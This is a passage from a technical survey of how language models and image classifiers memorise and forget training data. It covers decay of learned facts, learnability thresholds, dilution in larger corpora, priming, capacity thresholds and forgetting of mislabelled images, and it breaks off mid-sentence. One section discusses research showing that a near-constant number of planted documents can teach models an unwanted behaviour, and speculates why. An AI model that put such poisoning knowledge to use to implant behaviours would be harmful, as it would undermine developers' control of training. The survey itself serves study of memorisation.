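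An appendix table gives the estimated thresholds in "log(Tokens)" without naming the base. For exact sentences after identical repeats, in the 7-billion model at 500 billion tokens, the value is 11.02. The base must be 10, because natural logarithms would put the threshold at about 61,000 tokens, roughly a seventieth of a batch, and the researchers followed these facts for well over a thousand batches. The threshold is therefore 10^11.02, or about 105 billion tokens, which is about 25,000 steps at 4.19 million tokens per batch.

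The decay constant must use the same base. With a slope of 0.25 per tenfold increase in time, a line that reaches zero at 25,000 steps starts from full retention at about 2.5 steps, which is close to the peak. If the slope were per unit of the natural logarithm, the line would start from full retention at about 460 steps, but the facts had begun to fade long before that. The fitted line for this case gives the following values:

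| Steps since the last peak | Tokens since the last peak | Retention on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% |

Only the first three rows fall within the period the experiment covered, which ended about 1,500 steps after the last insertion. The threshold is nearly 17 times further out, so a small change in the slope would move it a long way. If the decay constant were 0.20 instead of 0.25 from step 1,500 on, the line would reach zero at about 50,000 steps. A true power law through the table's values at 100 and 1,000 steps would differ from the line by only about one percentage point at step 1,500, but it would leave 16% of the gain at step 25,000 and would have no threshold, because it never reaches zero.

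Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from their estimates. They expect it to vary between facts, depending for example on how many related facts the data contain and whether other documents contradict the fact. Their estimates also vary widely with the probe and the wording of the repeats. After 500 billion tokens of training, they range from 87 billion to about 760 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13 billion to 52 billion for the 1-billion-parameter model.

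Batch size affects the threshold more when it is counted in tokens than in steps. With batches of 128, the threshold in the worked example falls from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. In steps, it falls from about 25,000 to 10,750, a factor of only 2.3. The other factor of 16 comes from each step covering a sixteenth as many tokens, so the same text takes 16 times as many updates, each of which can disturb the fact.

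A model may also fail to learn a fact that recurs within the threshold. Suppose a fact returns every 10,000 steps, each encounter adds the same gain, and 10% of the total survives each interval. The peak after the second encounter is then 1.1 times the gain from one encounter, and further encounters raise it to only 1.11 times. With an interval of 1,000 steps and 35% retention, it levels off at 1.54 times. For a rare fact to become a likely answer, either retention must improve with repetition or the gains must add up in some more favourable way. The experiment doesn't show whether either happens over long intervals, because it used a single spacing of 100 steps. The threshold is useful mainly as a reminder to consider the interval between encounters as well as their number.

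### Does some of the gain remain?

An earlier study appears to contradict the idea that a gain can fade completely. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on Wikipedia text. To measure forgetting, they took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of held-out text, and then resumed training on the ordinary data. They measured the share of tokens in the held-out batch for which the model's top prediction was correct.

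The score fell by about one percentage point per pass through the data at first, and by the end it changed by a tenth of a point at most. Tirumala and colleagues call the lowest level the forgetting baseline. It was higher in larger models, and they conclude that larger models forget less. However, a higher baseline does not necessarily mean slower forgetting. The score also includes tokens that a model could predict without having trained on the batch, such as the second half of a common phrase. Larger models predict more of these, so part of their higher baseline may be general skill in predicting text.

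In the same experiments, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, kept rising on the special batch after the share of correct predictions had leveled off. This can happen because a token may remain the most likely choice while its probability falls from 60% to 40%, so the prediction still counts as correct. The steady decline in log probability that Chang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the floor that Tirumala and colleagues found. Neither study establishes how much of a fact remains in the long run.

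Repeating the special batch raised the floor by around one percentage point, while the spacing of the repeats changed it by only about a tenth of a point. The threshold account might lead one to expect a larger effect from spacing, but this test isn't very sensitive to it, because predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't depend on having seen that particular text before. Predicting names and numbers depends on it more. In a separate analysis, Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorised nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives, and suggested that these words work as identifiers for individual passages.

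In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) designed their measures of forgetting around such names. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 13 billion tokens from one general collection of text and then on 49 billion from another. On a random sample of the first collection, perplexity kept improving during the second stage. The share of correctly predicted tokens dipped very slightly at the switch and then rose, so by these two measures alone the model had forgotten almost nothing.

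They then selected people, places and other entities that appeared more often in the first collection than in the second. In one test, the model receives 32 tokens of original text ending with an entity's name, and the score is how many of the next 32 tokens it reproduces. In the other, it receives the 32 tokens before the name, and the score is whether the name appears in its continuation. Both scores dropped markedly after the switch and recovered slowly, even as perplexity on the same passages partly recovered. General improvement in predicting common words had hidden the loss of rarer information.

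The switch between collections makes this partly a test of sequential training. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained the model intensively on chosen entity passages, then continued on data with the same distribution as before, and the scores still fell sharply. More intensive training gave higher scores at first, but models trained less intensively tended to catch up, and only very intensive training left a lasting advantage. These models were weak to begin with. In a related run on mixed data, the model produced the missing name in only about 0.5% of cases, and even training directly on the test passages raised this to 1.4%. The tests detect changes in rare knowledge better than perplexity does, but a model of this size had little rare knowledge to begin with.

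### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments agree with the general pattern of gain and decay but don't confirm the particular constants. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of the newer OLMo-2 family from scratch on 210 billion tokens, including Chang and colleagues' fictional passages. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear to reach a set level at each stage. At the end, the average probability on the test was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the fictional entities correctly. The passages took up 26 million tokens, about one in 8,000. The experiment shows that a model can learn such facts during full pretraining if they return often enough, but it doesn't establish the minimum frequency needed, because the program kept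 changing the interval.

In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked three batches of ordinary data. The likelihood the model assigned to each batch rose sharply just after it trained on that batch, and a significant part of the increase then disappeared. So the pattern is not limited to invented facts or to the older OLMo models.

Final scores are harder to interpret because they don't distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it learned and then forgot. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a model with 70 billion weights that could recall only 62.7% of the facts in Wikipedia-style documents after further training on them, even though the training text had been elaborately rewritten.

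In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remembered facts after training on later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, finishing each fact before starting the next. In one condition, each fact appeared as the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, the model trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After 20 facts, the 4-billion-weight model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

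The obvious explanation is that varied examples store a fact more durably, but a follow-up experiment pointed elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues varied the training for an original fact and for the ten facts after it separately:

| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% correct | 47.8% correct |
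| Varied examples | 7.8% correct | 44.2% correct |

The form of the later training made a difference of about 38 percentage points, while the form of the original fact's training had no clear effect. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrasing a fact usually slowed its decay. After learning the facts, OLMo returned to a broad mixture of ordinary text, in batches of millions of tokens, whereas Qwen3 trained on a succession of single facts, one example at a time. Narrow, repetitive updates are more likely to push the weights consistently in one direction, and the harm they do may then outweigh any benefit of a better-stored fact, which would fit the gradient rule.

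O'Neill and colleagues also measured the log probability of a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact after training on the last fact. In these cases, the model still kept a median of 69% of the original gain in log probability for the earlier fact's sentence.

### Effects on unrelated answers

Seeing a new fact a few times can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In one of their examples, after training on a strange text about hurricanes that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model suggested vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water and used it for sand and human skin.

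The researchers collected 1,320 such texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords naming a colour, place, job or food. They trained a model on one text at a time, usually by placing the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme and compared the keyword's probability before and after training. The priming score is the average ratio of the probability after training to the probability before, where a rise from 0.1% to 2% is a ratio of 20. The effect was much weaker in sentences on other themes, such as jobs when the keyword was a colour.

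The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. Sun and colleagues found this relationship in three model families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. The 110 texts for each keyword shared the same test sentences, so differences in priming among those texts can't come from different starting probabilities in the tests.

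An unexpected word produces a large error and therefore a large weight update. An update that makes "vermilion" more likely after a phrase about joy may also make it more likely after other phrases about colour, an effect called priming. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In PaLM-2, priming and memorisation of the text grew together during the first five steps, but in Gemma and Llama they didn't. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

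Three encounters were enough for the relationship to appear, even when they were 20 batches apart. Three occurrences in a pretraining corpus might not have the same effect, because the batches are much larger. In a batch of eight, the new text is an eighth of the examples, while in Chang and colleagues' large batches a passage was part of one sequence in 2,048. The result applies more directly to fine-tuning on small batches.

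Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming while still letting the model learn the text. First, they rewrote a text to add intermediate phrases that made the keyword less surprising, which lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Second, they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM-2, this lowered the median score by 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen prediction of Wikipedia text. At least in these models, much of the spread into unrelated answers came from a small share of the weight changes, and the model could learn the text without them.

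## How often must a pattern appear for the model to keep it?

The number of times a model must encounter a pattern to keep it varies widely. In one experiment, a very small language model memorised a number from a single copy inserted into its training data. In another, a model with a hundred times as many weights had learned almost nothing about a set of invented people after about 3,000 encounters with each. The pattern's share of the training data explains part of this difference, and the rest depends on the model's size, the other data and the test used.

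### Counting copies and documents

Researchers know how many times a canary appears in the training data because they insert the copies themselves. Carlini and colleagues trained a language model twice with different settings and reached almost the same accuracy both times. With one set of settings, nine copies of a canary were enough to let them extract it from the trained model. With the other, the model memorised canaries much less strongly, so the number of copies needed depends on the training settings, even for the same string and kind of model.

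Memorisation also did not depend on training for too long. The model that completed the social security number had about 600,000 weights, too few to store its five megabytes of training text by rote. The researchers stopped training it when its loss on unseen text was lowest. Memorisation also began early in training in their other tests.

Facts in ordinary text are harder to count. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several large collections of training text with a program that recognises people, places and other entities. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest model in the BLOOM family, with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such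 documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. A count of 10 may therefore mean that three or four documents state the fact.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves by giving human annotators the relevant text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. This rules out bad wording as the reason models do worse on rare facts, though finding an answer in a text is a different task from recalling it.

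A retraining test gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, deleted every document they had matched to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had many matching documents, so those documents were probably the source of the right answers. For questions with few matching documents, the deletion made little difference because the first model had already answered them poorly. The test removed all the matching documents for a question, so it doesn't show what happens when the number of documents falls from, say, 10,000 to 1,000.

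Collecting more text may not help much with rare facts, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. The rank correlations between the counts in five collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well.

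Newer small models have improved, but they still miss most rare facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared several on PopQA, a set of questions that mostly concern little-known subjects:

| Model | All questions | Questions whose subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
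| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |
| LMEnt, trained only on Wikipedia | 7.4% | 66% |

The last model came close to Pythia and the first OLMo with less than 5% as many training tokens, probably because each Wikipedia fact makes up a far larger share of a corpus that contains only Wikipedia. All these models have fewer than two billion weights, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest current models. The quadrillion-weight estimate is also specific to BLOOM, and later evidence from three other model families, discussed below, suggests that the benefit of size varies among families.

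### The same count in a larger corpus

Common facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides their frequency. To isolate the effect of repetition, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*HUBBLE*, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into a large collection of web text, randomly assigning each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They first removed documents that already contained the longer texts and dropped any short text already in the collection. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models without the insertions.

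On nearly all the tests, the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and suggest using it to protect sensitive text. In the longer run, a text with 16 copies had its share of the data cut to a fifth and appeared about every 14,900 steps instead of about every 3,000. The model also went through 190,000 more updates. These all changed together, so the comparison can't show which change weakened memorisation.

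Carlini and colleagues' result with a single copy fits this pattern. The social security sentence was about 1/125,000 of their text, while one copy of an average Hubble insertion (about 98 tokens) is about a billionth of even the smaller Hubble corpus.

The Hubble researchers also ran membership inference tests on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the results of a simple loss-based test. Each score is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen inserted text above a randomly chosen text the model never saw, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

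| Text and model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books, 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies, 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
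| Exam questions with answers, 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions with answers, 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An 8-billion-weight model trained without the insertions scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same texts, so scores this close to 0.5 are little evidence of memorisation. In the larger model, 16 copies had the same effect as 64 in the smaller one for the book passages, and more effect for the exam questions. In these tests, a model eight times as large therefore needed about a quarter as many copies, or fewer, for the same effect.

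The number of copies that seems necessary also depends on the test. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had a detectably lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies, but it didn't continue passages word for word noticeably more often until there were 16. When a biography had 16 copies, the model picked out a missing personal detail almost every time if given the rest of the text, but did much worse if given only the person's name. Recall also varied between details in the same biography, though the model had seen them equally often. For example, email addresses were easier to recover from a short prompt than other details that came late in the text.

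A paraphrase may not work as a repetition of the original. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the exam questions, the models did no better than chance on the originals. With paraphrased biographies, however, the larger model identified 89% of missing details from the surrounding text, compared with 100% after exact copies. Paraphrases can therefore repeat a fact many times while rarely or never including a particular form of question.

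### When a constant number is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to teach models an unwanted behaviour across a range of model and corpus sizes. This seems to conflict with dilution, because if only the documents' share of the corpus mattered, a larger corpus would need proportionally more of them.

Both results could be right if patterns fade at different rates. Suppose a pattern has n encounters at random points in a run of N steps. Each encounter adds a gain G, and each step removes a small fraction λ of whatever the model has gained so far. At the end of training, the expected gain is about

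G · n · (1 − e^(−λN)) / (λN)

If λN is small, very little fades during the run and the total is close to nG, so the number of encounters determines the result. If λN is large, the total is close to G · (n/N) / λ, which depends on the pattern's share of the run, n/N. The following values are for 16 encounters that each add a gain of 1, in runs about as long as Hubble's:

| Fraction lost per step | Gain left after 48,000 steps | Gain left after 240,000 steps |
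|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The longer run lowers the gain by 9% in the first case and by 80% in the second. This simplified model assumes that facts fade at a constant rate, but the facts Chang and colleagues studied did not.

The gradient rule implies that λ should be small for a pattern that ordinary data rarely disturb. A behaviour tied to a very unusual context may be such a pattern, because little else in the corpus trains the model's response to that context. An invented biography competes with thousands of other documents that train the model to complete sentences about where people were born and what they do for a living. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring how fast both kinds of pattern fade in the same model.

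A pass-or-fail test may also hide the dilution. At 256 copies, the membership test separates the Hubble texts almost perfectly in both model sizes, although the table shows a wide gap between the sizes at 16 copies. A researcher who tested only the highest count would conclude that model size makes no difference. Similarly, a planted behaviour could be weaker in a larger corpus and still pass a test for its presence. There is also less to learn in a single consistent response than in a biography with seven or more details.

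The timing of the encounters may also matter. A larger corpus spreads the same number of copies further apart, but the model may forget only a little more if forgetting slows over time. On Chang and colleagues' fitted line with a decay constant of 0.25, a model loses another 17 percentage points of the last gain when the interval is five times as long, provided the interval stays below the learnability threshold. Chance also affects the result. If 16 copies fall at random points, the last one comes on average about 6 billion tokens before the end of a 100-billion-token run and 29 billion before the end of a 500-billion-token run. In Hubble's other runs, which inserted the texts only in certain parts of training, the timing of the copies did affect what remained. It is unknown whether timing explains the difference between the two findings.

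### Abrupt thresholds

In all these explanations, learning increases gradually with the number of encounters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found sudden jumps in learning instead. They created biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and mixed them into web text. The wording of a biography changed each time the model encountered it. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

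A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of its training data or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30%. When a model with 410 million weights was trained on 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at 40%. At a fixed share, models below a certain size learned almost nothing, while larger ones learned most of the biographies.

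Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, its accuracy was still close to zero after it had encountered each biography about 3,000 times. At shares above 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share. Below 40%, it grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

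Their explanation starts from the limited amount of information that a model can store. Storing one more bit about a biography lowers the loss only when that biography comes up, and storing one more bit about general web text lowers the loss on the rest of the data. The model with the lowest total loss therefore uses each bit where it reduces the loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within that share, and M the capacity already used for web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A · M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, the two benefits are

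one more bit on a fact: r · p

one more bit on web text: (1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

If a fact in the biographies comes up once in a million predictions, storing another bit of it saves one bit of loss per million predictions. In a small model, using that bit for web text might save two, so the lowest loss comes from storing no biographies, even if they would all fit. A larger model has already captured the most useful regularities of web text, so another bit there might save only half a bit, and the biographies become the better use of capacity. Because the biographies are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at the same model size, which is why accuracy jumps.

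The argument also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to M^(−(α+1)), where M is the model's size. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and measured an exponent of 1.152. By that measurement, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

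Another experiment tested frequency more directly. The 410-million-weight model had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, so the researchers discarded some and repeated the rest more often in the freed space. Accuracy rose to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and to 39.8% when they kept 56%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare and accuracy fell back to near zero. On real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short summaries made each fact about three times as frequent, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

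The capacity argument assumes that training makes the best use of the model's capacity. It leaves out data order and forgetting, so it can't establish whether the model never learns anything about a fact that appears less often than the threshold, or partly learns it and keeps forgetting it. Rapid forgetting between appearances could also keep accuracy near zero, although it doesn't obviously predict the exponent.

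The threshold may be another reason Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number of documents. Developers often enlarge the model and the corpus together. If both grow tenfold, a fixed number of documents makes up a tenth of its former share of the corpus, but the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 14. The number of documents required would therefore fall slightly, to about 70% of what it was. Extending a result about biographies to planted behaviours is conjecture, and the calculation does not apply when only the corpus grows.

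Average accuracy can also rise smoothly with the document count even if each fact has its own sharp threshold. The questions that Kandpal and colleagues used cover many kinds of fact, and their document counts were imprecise, so sharp thresholds could look gradual in their results. Gu and colleagues looked for thresholds in trained models, using visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how common a fact is. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects, but how quickly the required popularity fell with model size differed between families.

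### Rare facts gained and common facts lost

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether a model keeps any ordinary fact that is common enough, as a threshold might suggest. They recorded which Wikipedia passages their model trained on at each step. Their method finds the right passages even when the text uses a nickname or a pronoun, and it was correct more than 97% of the time in their checks. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the model's accuracy better than page visits or a count of either name alone.

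They tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 steps and looked at the facts that had appeared since the previous test. A fact counted as learned if the model had failed every question about it at the earlier test and answered at least one correctly at the later one. The reverse counted as forgotten. A fact's frequency was the number of passages in those 20,000 steps that mentioned both the subject and the answer, rather than its total over all of training.

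Over all the stretches combined, Gottesman and colleagues report that the model learned 8% of facts with 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. A fact in the second group came up at least once every 20 steps on average, so a long wait between encounters can't explain why the model forgot it. These rates of gain and loss don't mean that the model ended up knowing rare facts better than common ones. It learned common facts at a higher rate and knew more of them to begin with, so it had more of them to forget.

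Some of the gains on rare facts may be good guesses. A model can guess a person's nationality from their name, and the Hubble models trained without the invented biographies did this better than chance. Some of the losses may be small changes in probability that leave the right answer slightly less likely than its closest rival, when before it was slightly more likely. The LMEnt results don't directly support either explanation, since they show only whether an answer was right.

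The wording of the passages is another possible cause. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, the ones the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both names written out, instead of phrases such as "the 47th president". The difference was smaller for less common facts and absent for the rarest, whose passages nearly always gave both names. Establishing whether the wording itself affects the model's answers would require an experiment that replaces the indirect mentions with names.

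## Are unusual examples forgotten faster than ordinary ones?

A network may forget one image much sooner than another, even if it sees both equally often. Experiments seem to disagree on whether networks forget unusual images first. In one set of experiments, networks switched between right and wrong answers most often on unusual images. In another, they remembered rare images much longer than mislabelled ones, and in a third, traces of hard images lasted longest. Much of the disagreement arises because "unusual" can mean rare, difficult or mislabelled, and because the experiments measured different kinds of forgetting.

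### Why a network may need to memorise single examples

Image classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training data while getting only 50–80% of new images right. To fit that much, a network has to learn the label (the answer attached to each training image) even for outliers and mislabeled images, where no general pattern predicts it. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that learning these labels is necessary for the best accuracy on many kinds of data, although textbook theory treats it as a fault.

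He argues that a class is made up of many subgroups, a few common and most rare, which gives the data a "long tail". Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species, angle and setting. Any sample of n training examples will include some subgroups with exactly one member. If nothing else in the data predicts that member's label, the network can get it right only by memorising it. Memorising it improves accuracy on new data if the subgroup makes up around 1/n of all data, because similar examples will turn up again. If the subgroup is far rarer, the improvement is close to zero. But one example isn't enough to determine how common its subgroup is, so a network that memorises the useful examples must also memorise ones from these much rarer subgroups.

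Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that exactly one of its members appeared among the n training examples:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

E averages over the possible frequencies α, and α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of drawing a subgroup exactly once. If there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i, then τ is about 0.47/n. In that case, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. For a task with ten equally common classes, Feldman estimates that failing to fit the data adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

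The bound assumes that the learning method has no advance information about which subgroups are common and can't infer one subgroup's label from the others. It also assumes that all members of a subgroup share a label, and that learning one member makes the right answer more likely on the rest. The argument also covers wrong labels, provided the label in the data is still the one most likely to be right. It does not cover a mislabelled example from a common subgroup, because the other members show the right label and memorising the wrong one can do harm. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to more typical data sets.

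The theory describes what a model should contain after training, but it leaves out the order of training. The order matters because a network that memorises a one-off example early and forgets it before training ends loses as much accuracy as one that never learned it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on images. They scored the memorisation of each training example as

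mem = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

Researchers trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, because retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. For each image, they compared how often networks that had trained on it labelled it correctly with how often the other networks did. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the difference was at least 30 percentage points for about 32% of the images. Removing those images from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

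The theory also predicts that some test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the network had memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs. They involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on one training image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy on the matching test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those were visually similar images from different sources.

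A high memorisation score doesn't distinguish a useful rare example from a mistake. Feldman and Zhang's highest-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, useful examples can be identified only by their effect on other examples.

### Flips during ordinary training

The memorisation score compares finished networks, so it doesn't show whether a network forgot an example during training. Toneva and colleagues counted how often a network went from classifying an image correctly to getting it wrong, and in their experiments it forgot unusual images most often. In CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images were ambiguous or odd, such as a truck on a brown background, while those never forgotten were obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky. When the researchers randomly changed the labels of 20% of the images,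 the network forgot the mislabelled images most, and it either forgot each one at least once or never learned it. It forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels. Chance explains little of this, since images were forgotten at most twice when the updates were randomly shuffled.

The network saw each image once per epoch, so a flip shows only that the other updates in between changed its answer. The count also depends on how early the network first learns an image. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tried to find mislabelled images by their flip counts, but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on MNIST and CIFAR-100. They suspect that networks often learn mislabelled images so late that few flips can follow. Their runs lasted at most 100 epochs and stopped early once the network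 had fitted everything. Toneva and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Images that flip often can still be useful for training. When Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, accuracy generally fell further the more often the removed images had flipped. The trend reversed only for the images that flipped most, possibly because these included outliers and mislabelled images. The researchers could remove the 30% of images that flipped least with almost no loss of accuracy.

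### When training moves on

Suppose a network memorises two odd photographs and then never trains on them again. One shows a golden retriever mislabelled "cat", and the other shows a correctly labelled Bedlington terrier, a rare breed of dog that looks like a lamb. Later batches contain plenty of retrievers labelled "dog", and each one pushes the network's answer for the first photograph from "cat" towards "dog". If those batches contain nothing like the terrier, they change the answer for the second photograph only slightly and in no consistent direction.

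Suppose each photograph has a score that starts at 10, and the network keeps the original label while the score is above zero. If each later step lowers the retriever's score by 0.1, the network drops the label "cat" after 100 steps. If each step instead moves the terrier's score up or down by 0.1 at random, the score has typically moved by only 1 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps the typical movement is 10, and the chance that the network gets the terrier wrong is only about 16%.

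Maini and colleagues observed a similar difference in real networks. They split image data sets into random halves and, in the main experiments, mislabelled 10% of the images in both halves. They trained a network on the first half until it reproduced every label, then trained it on the second half and recorded when it stopped giving each image from the first half the label it had learned. The networks forgot the wrong labels quickly but kept many of the correct ones to the end. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images with a score of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. In artificial data with only a handful of examples from each rare group, the network forgot those examples slowly.

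Another experiment tested difficulty by mixing handwritten digits with the harder CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelling a tenth of each. The network learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images but forgot these photographs much less readily, so examples that are learned slowly aren't always forgotten quickly.

The test of rarity in real photographs is weaker. It used 20 classes built from CIFAR-100, each with subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned the small subgroups later, but subgroup size had little effect on how soon it forgot an image. But the images were split at random, so the second half still contained about 16 images from each of the smallest subgroups. Because the network kept training on similar images, the result doesn't show that it would remember a one-off example.

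A network can forget a correctly labelled example if later data contradict it. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it quickly forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. It had apparently learned to use the background as a shortcut, which further training strengthened. Similarly, many pictures of lambs labelled "sheep" could make a network forget that a Bedlington terrier, which looks like a lamb, is a dog.

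Typical examples have an advantage because training on other data reinforces them. Toneva and colleagues alternated training between 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had never flipped from correctly classified to misclassified and 5,000 that had, spending 20 epochs on each set. The network barely forgot the first set while training on the second, but forgot much of the second while training on the first. However, the second set didn't contain only rare images, since most CIFAR-10 images flipped at least once in five runs.

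### Why rare examples can survive for a while

Maini and colleagues proved two theorems about a two-class linear classifier. In their setup, each group of examples has its own informative inputs, and all the inputs contain random noise. The first half of the data includes one mislabelled example from a common group and one correctly labelled example from a rare group. The second half has no mislabelled examples and none from the rare group.

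One theorem concerns a limited period of training on the second half. Each update adds multiples of the new examples to the weights, so it changes an old example's score according to how much the old example overlaps with the new ones. The mislabelled example overlaps strongly with correctly labelled members of its own group, which steadily push its score towards the true label. The rare example overlaps with the new data only through noise. So, with high probability, at some point in this period the classifier assigns the mislabelled example its true label and still gets the rare one right. The chance that this fails to happen falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows, provided the informative inputs remain a fixed share.

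The other theorem concerns unlimited training on the second half. With the loss function they use, the weights after t steps are

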